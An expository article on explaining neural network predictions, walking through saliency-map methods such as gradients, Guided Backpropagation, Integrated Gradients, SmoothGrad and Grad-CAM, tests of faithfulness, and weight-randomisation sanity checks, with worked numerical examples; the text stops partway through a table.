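# Saliency Maps, Attention Weights and GNNExplainer as Explanations of Deep Models

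## What does it mean to explain a prediction of a neural network?

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It computes these scores through layers of arithmetic that depend on many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the scores fit a collection of labelled examples. Nobody writes down what makes a photograph a picture of a dog, so there is no rule to look up when a trained network predicts "dog". Explanation methods instead try to identify which parts of the input the prediction depended on.

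Three explanation methods are widely used. Saliency maps mark pixels for convolutional networks, attention weights mark words for text models, and GNNExplainer marks a small part of a graph for graph neural networks.

### Three networks and their scores

One network has to name the object in a photograph of a pomeranian with a tennis ball. Another has to decide whether a warm film review that ends with the rating "7/10" is positive. A third has to predict whether a molecule of carbon rings with a nitro group attached (one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms) causes mutations in bacteria.

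Convolutional networks can classify photographs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained one on 1.3 million images. It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer slides 96 filters across the picture, each a grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. This gives a grid of responses, which are high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then sets negative responses to zero and keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Four more layers do much the same to the output of the layer below. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the fourth to things like dog faces, and the fifth to entire objects. The last layers combine these responses into one score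 for each of 1,000 classes.

To classify the review, an attention model first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and mixes in information from the words around it. This gives each position in the text a hidden state. A hidden state is the vector a network computes for a word, a node or an image position at an intermediate layer. The model then combines the hundreds of hidden states into a single vector with a weighted sum. Each position gets an attention weight between 0 and 1, the weights add up to 1, and each weight multiplies that position's value vector, the content the position passes on. A final layer converts the sum into scores for "positive" and "negative". Transformers, the architecture of current language models, repeat this operation at every layer and for every position, and run several sets of attention weights, called heads, in parallel (Kadem and Zheng, 2026,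 *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*).

In the molecule, atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. A graph neural network first gives each atom a vector that records, for instance, its element. It then updates the vectors by message passing, in which every node combines its own vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. Bahi (2026) notes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the order of the neighbours makes no difference and that all nodes share the same update rule. One trained network can therefore process molecules of any size. After *k* rounds, a node's vector carries information from up to *k* bonds away. The nitrogen atom needs one round to receive information from both oxygens, and the ring carbon next to it needs two. Finally, the network pools all the node vectors, for example by summing them, and computes the class scores from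 the result.

The raw score that a classifier gives a class is its logit. The usual way to turn logits into probabilities is the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the photograph gets logits of 3 for "pomeranian", 1 for "tennis ball" and 0 for "cat", with no other classes. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a change to the picture lowers the "tennis ball" logit to −1 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "pomeranian" rises to 0.94, even though its logit is still 3. Explaining a logit is therefore slightly different from explaining a probability, and a method must target one or the other.

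Many explanation methods rely on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input or a weight changes very slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the "pomeranian" logit from 3.00 to 3.02, the gradient of that logit with respect to that pixel is about 2. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while these methods keep the weights fixed and take gradients with respect to the input.

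### Attributions and what they look like

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much that part contributed to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as a vector $\phi(f, x)$ with one entry for each feature of the input $x$, where $f$ is usually the logit of the class in question. Attribution is only one way to explain a prediction. Others include citing similar training examples and stating a rule.

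For the photograph, an attribution is a heat map over the image, perhaps brightest on the dog's face. For the review, it is a set of highlighted words, with darker highlights for higher scores. For the molecule, it is a score on each bond. Keeping only the high-scoring bonds leaves an explanation subgraph, which might be the nitro group and the carbon attached to it.

Saliency maps, attention weights and GNNExplainer all provide post-hoc explanations, which someone computes for a trained model without changing it. By contrast, a person can understand a model such as a small decision tree by reading its structure. Attention weights seem like an awkward case because the network computes them as part of its own arithmetic, without a separate procedure. Kadem and Zheng still count reading them as post-hoc explanation. This seems right, because the claim that a high weight means an important word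 goes beyond the computation itself and needs evidence.

An explanation needs supporting evidence because different methods can disagree about the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one sentence and one sentiment classifier. The word "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from the fourth. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on actors' names could not have told from these scores whether it did. Disagreement also appeared in a comparison of six methods on four tasks, cited by Sarpong and Commey, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

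### A convincing explanation can be false

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction.

A convincing explanation of a prediction can miss what the prediction depended on. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a system that searches for small edits that flip a classifier's output. In one example, a film reviewer praises the depth of the characters and the "outstanding acting abilities" of the cast, calls the film fun, and closes with "7/10". The classifier, which was right on 95.9 per cent of test reviews, labelled the review positive. Changing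 only "7/10" to "4/10" flipped the prediction to negative. An explanation that highlighted the praise would satisfy nearly any reader, but it would miss the one token that changed the label when edited. Across 902 reviews that the system could flip with very small edits, the tokens it removed most disproportionately to reach a negative prediction included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10".

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve,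 though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked. They add that an explanation of a large network is unlikely to be perfectly faithful, since it simplifies, and that it makes more sense to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Ways to test faithfulness

If a part of the input mattered, taking it away should change the output. The simplest test built on this idea is leave-one-out: remove one part, run the network again, and record the difference. Zeiler and Fergus did it with a grey square that they moved across the photograph. With the square over the pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". For text, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) measured how erasing a word changes the log-likelihood of the correct label. *AISA* (2026), a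 framework for highway construction safety, uses the version with probabilities:

$$\text{score}(w_j) = p_k(x) - p_k(x \text{ without } w_j)$$

Here $k$ is the class the model predicted. A large positive score means the word supported the prediction, a score near zero means the prediction did not depend on it, and a negative score means the word counted against the class. Negative scores also occur with images. In an occlusion map for "tiger cat" in *Grad-CAM* (2016), covering some regions raised the score for that class, possibly because they contained evidence for a competing class.

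Leave-one-out is itself a way of producing attributions. To test an attribution that came from somewhere else, researchers use the deletion test: remove the parts that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction changes. The reverse test keeps only those parts and checks whether the prediction survives. Consider a three-word review, "superb moving film", and a classifier with these made-up outputs:

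| Words left in | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb moving film | 0.96 |
| moving film | 0.92 |
| superb film | 0.93 |
| superb moving | 0.97 |
| superb | 0.91 |
| moving | 0.88 |
| film | 0.52 |

Suppose explanation A ranks the words "superb", "moving", "film", and explanation B ranks them in reverse. Deleting A's top word lowers the probability by 0.04, and deleting its top two lowers it by 0.44, an average drop of 0.24. Deleting B's top word raises the probability by 0.01, and deleting its top two lowers it by 0.05, an average drop of 0.02. A does far better on this deletion test. It also does better when only the top word is kept, since the probability is 0.91 for "superb" alone and 0.52 for "film" alone.

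The same table shows a weakness of leave-one-out. Either "superb" or "moving" is sufficient for a confident "positive", so removing just one of them barely changes the prediction. Leave-one-out therefore scores them at only 0.04 and 0.03, close to the −0.01 for "film", and their effect appears only when both are removed. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this family assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is not true here.

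DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two tests into standard measures for text. Write $m(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class and $r$ for the words the explanation selects:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low because it measures how much the prediction's score drops when only the explanation remains. Graph researchers use closely related measures called fidelity.

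DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME on film reviews. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), repeatedly masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. Attention was the more plausible explanation, agreeing better with the passages that human annotators had marked. It scored 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But LIME was more faithful on the deletion test, where removing its top words cut the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention's top words and 0.058 for random ones. The two methods scored about the same on sufficiency (0.093 and 0.097).

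A well-known drawback of deletion tests is that a photograph with a hole in it or a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats these tests as specific diagnostics, and also regards how to validate faithfulness measures as an open problem.

Another approach is to construct data for which the correct explanation is known in advance. Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial tokens into copies of ordinary texts and let those tokens alone determine the label. They then trained a classifier on both the original and the altered texts. It was at least 99.7 per cent accurate on test texts containing the tokens, while a classifier trained without the tokens was 50 per cent accurate, no better than chance. The first classifier must therefore have used the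 planted tokens, so they can serve as a ground-truth explanation, and a good attribution should rank them at the top. Some popular methods failed to do this even for simple rules. The test covers only rules simple enough to plant. It also differs from measuring agreement with human annotators, who mark what ought to matter and cannot know what the model used.

### What people want explanations for

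The purpose of an explanation determines how much faithfulness matters and which test is relevant. Some people want to learn about their data. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity in which message headers and authors' names revealed the topic. A classifier that relied on them scored 94.0 per cent on held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent on religious and atheist websites. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning looked at the words the explanations picked out and deleted those that seemed irrelevant, and the retrained classifiers did better on the websites.

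Others want to catch a model relying on a shortcut, a feature that happens to predict the label in the training data. *Why Should I Trust You?* also reports a test with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After seeing explanations, the number of graduate students who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25 out of 27, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The sample is small, and snow is easy to recognise once an explanation highlights it.

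Saliency maps did much less well under harder conditions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to depend on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also tended to highlight it for classifiers that did not use it, and they performed poorly on the blurred background throughout. In a study with 200 participants, people who saw saliency maps but had not been warned about the shortcut did not clearly reject the faulty model. A method may therefore be good enough to confirm a suspicion about a visible feature but still be poor at revealing a problem that nobody has thought of.

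Some people must act on a single prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may well be worse for the judge than no explanation.

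## How is a saliency map computed from a convolutional network?

A saliency map is an attribution that gives each pixel or region of an image a score for one class. Moving a grey square across the pomeranian photograph produces one, but the network has to run again for every position of the square. Gradients take much less computation, since one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give a value for every pixel. Most saliency methods use gradients, and researchers have added new methods mainly to fix faults in earlier ones.

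### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so the pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, matter most to the class. A convolutional network is far from linear, but very close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its logit $S_c$ for class $c$:

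$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $w$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training, computes it by working back from the logit to the image, one layer at a time. A colour picture has three gradient values per pixel, one for each colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest:

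$$M_{ij} = \max_{ch} |w_{ij,ch}|$$

A pixel with gradients of 0.3 for red, −0.8 for green and 0.1 for blue therefore gets a score of 0.8.

Without the sign, a bright spot on the map could mark a pixel that raises the logit when it gets lighter or one that lowers it. Dropping the sign may be sensible for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign carries information about the class.

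Simonyan and colleagues interpret the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, so they used the map to enter a 2013 localisation contest. They started a colour-based segmentation from the map and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which, unlike theirs, was trained on object locations. The gradient can therefore locate objects roughly, but it measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which can differ a great deal from how much a pixel contributed to the score.

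A small example in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, makes the difference plain. It uses one input and one ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the plain gradient method gives the input no credit, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1. Researchers call this saturation. In the photograph, the network might need only some of the dog's fur to be confident. A little more or less fur would then barely change the logit, and the gradient on the fur would be close to zero. Leave-one-out had a similar problem with "superb moving film", where either adjective was enough.

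The other common complaint is that gradient maps look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the picture.

### Guided Backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) aimed to produce cleaner pictures in *Striving for Simplicity*. Zeiler and Fergus had already projected the activity of high-layer units back to the image using deconvolution. This method relied on a record of where the largest response occurred in each neighbourhood of a max-pooling layer, which keeps only that response. Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without max-pooling layers, and deconvolution gave no recognisable images for its higher layers.

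Deconvolution and ordinary backpropagation differ essentially in what they do at a ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores the forward pass and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided Backpropagation applies both rules. With $a$ for the input to the ReLU and $g$ for the signal arriving from the layer above, it passes on

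$$g \cdot \mathbf{1}(a > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(g > 0)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four made-up cases cover the possibilities:

| Input $a$ | Signal $g$ | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel therefore appears in the map only if it connects to the output through a path on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. Most pixels don't meet this condition, so the map shows sharp edges, eyes and whiskers on an empty background.

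The sharpness comes at a price. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient, and it can miss inputs to which the network is plainly sensitive. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ the output is 1. Lowering $x_2$ to 0 raises the output to 2, and raising $x_2$ to 2 lowers it to 0. The plain gradient for $x_2$ is correctly −1. But Guided Backpropagation gives $x_2$ a score of 0, because it discards the negative signal that reaches the inner ReLU on $x_2$. Saturation does not cause this zero score, since the function is not flat at this point.

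Guided Backpropagation maps also depend little on the class. *Grad-CAM* includes a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. When 43 crowd workers were asked which of two categories a map depicted, they were right 44 per cent of the time. Smilkov and colleagues also found that this method separated classes worst of those they compared, but did not settle why. Sarpong and Commey cite a more troubling finding, that the maps look much the same when random numbers replace the network's trained weights.

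### Gradient times input

To estimate what a pixel contributes as it stands, one can multiply its gradient by its value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function. For example, if a logit is $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, the gradients are 2 and 0.5, so the logit is four times as sensitive to $x_1$. The products of gradient and input are 0.2 and 0.4, so $x_2$ supplies two thirds of the logit. The two rankings are opposite but both correct, because one measures sensitivity and the other measures contribution.

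Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues also proved that this method, though derived quite differently, reduces to gradient times input when all activations are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes maps look crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the crispness may come from the input image. A black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. Pixels with a value of 0 can never appear in the map, so if 0 encodes black, the map for a correctly classified black ball on a white background leaves out the ball.

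Multiplying the gradient by the input does not fix saturation either, since 2 times a gradient of 0 is still 0. Shrikumar and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that classified DNA sequences 200 letters long. A sequence was positive only if it contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the example they plot, gradient times input missed GATA entirely, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, so it can detect a difference even where the gradient is zero.

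### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues also compare the input with a reference, which they call the baseline, but they keep true gradients. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For a photograph with a black baseline, this amounts to fading the picture up from black. The method averages the gradient over the whole journey and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel travelled:

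$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the saturated example, the line runs from the baseline 0 to the input 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. The method works here because it includes gradients from the first half of the line, where changing the input still changes the output.

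The agreement is no accident. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof first uses the chain rule to write the output's rate of change along the line as the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times that pixel's total change in value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from start to finish gives the total change in the output.

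In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over equal steps, and completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough steps. With five steps, the gradients in the example are taken at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Two of them are 1 and the rest are 0, so the attribution is 0.8, which is a fifth less than the output. With 25 steps it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the value completeness requires, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With a single step and a baseline of zero, the formula becomes gradient times input.

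"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Integrated Gradients meets this condition because it uses only gradients of the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not, and the paper shows a pair of equivalent networks for which both methods give different attributions.

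One application suggests that the scores can reveal facts about a network's design. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They checked the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each type of bond contributed identically.

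### What the baseline decides

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), both inputs rise together and Integrated Gradients gives each of them ½. From the baseline (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes, so it gets 1 and $x_1$ gets 0. The output is 0 at both baselines, so the attributions correctly sum to 1 in each case. The first baseline compares the output with having neither input, and the second compares it with having only $x_1$.

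The usual baseline for images is black, so pixels that are already black again score 0 whatever their gradients are, because they don't differ from the baseline. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) counts this among the method's drawbacks and suggests that there may be no baseline that suits all inputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. The second condition matters because imperceptible changes to a photograph of a microscope can make the network score it at zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, traces of it would appear in the attributions. The baseline can be a black image, noise or a blurred copy of the input photograph. Another approach averages the results over many baselines drawn from the training images, so that no single colour represents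 the absence of signal.

The straight line is also a choice, since any smooth path between the same two points gives attributions with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, a property called symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep the remaining properties and may violate only symmetry.

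Even symmetry does not settle every case. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. An alternative method switches the inputs on one at a time, in both orders, and averages the effects. Neither input has an effect until the other is on, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. The mathematics guarantees a consistent account, but the user still has to choose the baseline image.

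### SmoothGrad

The specks on gradient maps have at least two possible causes. The network may depend on scattered pixels, or the gradient at one image may poorly represent how the network behaves on very similar images. Smilkov and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. They gradually changed a photograph's pixel values by random amounts too small for a person to notice, and recorded the gradient for a single pixel along the way. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, yet the gradient fluctuated strongly.

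Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the picture, computes the gradient map $M_c$, and repeats this $n$ times to get an average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In the SmoothGrad experiments, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little further visible difference.

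Suppose a pixel in the background has gradients of 4, −3, 3 and −4 in four noisy copies of an image, and a pixel on the dog has 1, 2, 1 and 2. In the first copy alone, the background pixel looks four times as important. Averaged over all four, the background pixel scores 0 and the dog pixel 1.5. But if a program takes absolute values before averaging, the background pixel scores 3.5 and again looks more important. The formula in Smilkov and colleagues averages signed gradients, while Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average. Sarpong and Commey point out that only the signed version is an exact gradient, that of a blurred version of the network's function. Anyone who reports a SmoothGrad map should say which version it is.

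The evidence that SmoothGrad improves saliency maps is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. By coherent they meant that the highlights fell on the object, which is a judgement of plausibility. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth to measure against, and that the specks might accurately describe the network, in which case smoothing would remove something true. The averaging also introduces its own noise into the maps, part of which *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes to copies in which the added noise pushes pixels outside their valid range.

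SmoothGrad also leaves most of the saturation problem in place. In the example with $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never takes the input below 1, where the slope begins, so the average gradient stays practically 0. But SmoothGrad can be applied on top of other methods, and Smilkov and colleagues found that it made maps from Integrated Gradients look more coherent too.

### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

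All the methods so far trace the output back to individual pixels. Another approach stops at the last convolutional layer, whose units respond to things like faces and wheels in particular regions of the image. Each filter's grid of responses is a feature map.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks with a very simple final stage. It adds up each feature map $A^k$ over all positions and takes a weighted sum of the totals, with one weight $w_k^c$ for each map and class. Since the order of addition makes no difference, one can form the weighted sum at each position first:

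$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} = S_c$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Its values add up exactly to the logit, so it fully accounts for how the network's last step computes the score. The map also differs clearly between classes. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

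Most networks of the time had a more complicated final stage, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace it and retrain the networks. This raised VGGnet's classification error from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. AlexNet's error rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, then fell to 44.9 per cent when they added two more convolutional layers. The resulting map explains the modified network, so it is of limited use to someone who wants to understand the original.

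*Grad-CAM* removes the need for retraining by computing the weights from gradients. For class $c$ with logit $y^c$ and a feature map $A^k$ with $Z$ positions, the weight is the average gradient over the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

On the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, these weights equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor.

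The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions, with average gradients of 0.5 and −0.25:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

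Before the ReLU, the top left corner counts for the class and the bottom right corner counts against it by the same amount. The ReLU keeps the positive value and sets the negative one to zero, so the bottom right corner looks the same as the two corners that were already zero. A reader of the finished map could not know that the picture contained equally strong evidence against the class.

The ReLU helps to locate objects. When the researchers drew boxes around the highlighted regions, the error was 59.65 per cent with the ReLU and 74.98 per cent without it. That is a good reason to use it for finding the dog, but a weaker one for explaining a close call between "dog" and "cat", where the evidence against each class matters as much as the evidence for it. The ReLU removes the evidence against a class, but reversing the sign of the gradients recovers it. In the example, the weights become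 −0.5 and 0.25, and the ReLU now leaves 0.5 in the bottom right corner. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, drop the final ReLU from their own variant, SplitCAM.

Averaging the gradients can also lose information. Suppose the gradients for $A^2$ are −3 at the top left, 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, so that their average is still −0.25. $A^2$ is active only at the bottom right, where the gradient is positive, so a slightly stronger activation there would raise the logit. Grad-CAM still counts this corner as evidence against the class, because the average includes the negative gradient at the top left, where the activation is zero. LayerCAM, a later variant whose formula Zimmermann and Loho give, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and would score the corner at +4. The problem cannot arise in the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, because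 their final stage treats all positions alike, which makes the gradient the same across each map.

### Pixel detail or coarse regions

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In VGG, a standard network, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gets one value per 16 by 16 block. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which gives the highlighted regions their smooth outlines. In one failure shown in *Grad-CAM*, the map did not highlight some very thin bicycles, possibly because of its low resolution. Using an earlier layer with a finer grid does not help much, because units there respond to simpler patterns and the maps locate the object less accurately.

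Guided Grad-CAM is meant to combine class separation with fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the product shows the stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog. It also raised the crowd workers' success at naming the depicted category from 44 to 61 per cent. But only the coarse Grad-CAM map separates the classes well. The fine lines inside the highlighted region still come from Guided Backpropagation and share its faults, so the visible stripes are weak evidence that the network used stripes to choose "tiger cat".

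The choice of method also depends on what someone wants to know. A pure black pixel on the pomeranian's nose may have a large plain gradient, because making the nose slightly lighter would lower the logit. Its Integrated Gradients score from a black baseline is exactly 0, because the pixel is the same in the photograph and the baseline. Grad-CAM may well colour it bright red, because it lies in a block where units that favour "pomeranian" respond strongly. These results are compatible because the plain gradient measures local sensitivity, Integrated Gradients measures the pixel's share of the change in output between a black picture and the photograph, and Grad-CAM shows where the evidence for the class lies.

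## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

A network's trained weights hold everything it has learned. If we replace them with random numbers, the network can only guess, and its saliency map for "pomeranian" should change. A map that stays the same cannot depend on anything the network learned, even if it outlines the dog neatly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One randomises the weights, and the other randomises the labels in the training data.

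### Replacing the weights

In the main version of the weight test, the researchers replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and recompute the map. They then do the same to the layer below, and continue downwards until no trained weights remain. Another version randomises only a single layer and leaves the others as trained.

The researchers randomised their largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a network without convolutions, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

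They compared two maps by ranking the pixels in each by score and computing the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They did this with signed scores and again with absolute values. For photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure of whether both maps have edges in the same directions. All four measures were close to zero when they compared real maps with noise, so a high value means that two maps have something in common.

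Plain gradient maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the network's weights, and Grad-CAM maps changed too. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same on every network and dataset tested, whichever layers the researchers randomised. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights. A doctor could study such a map without learning anything about how the trained network estimates age.

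Grad-CAM's pass is not entirely clear-cut, because its SSIM values on Inception v3 stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The maps also remained very similar as measured by SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

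The likeness comes from the picture. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, and the picture does not change when the weights do. Here is a made-up example with four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient, trained network | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient, random network | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
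| Product, trained network | 1 | −2 | 3 | −4 |
| Product, random network | 1 | 2 | −3 | −4 |

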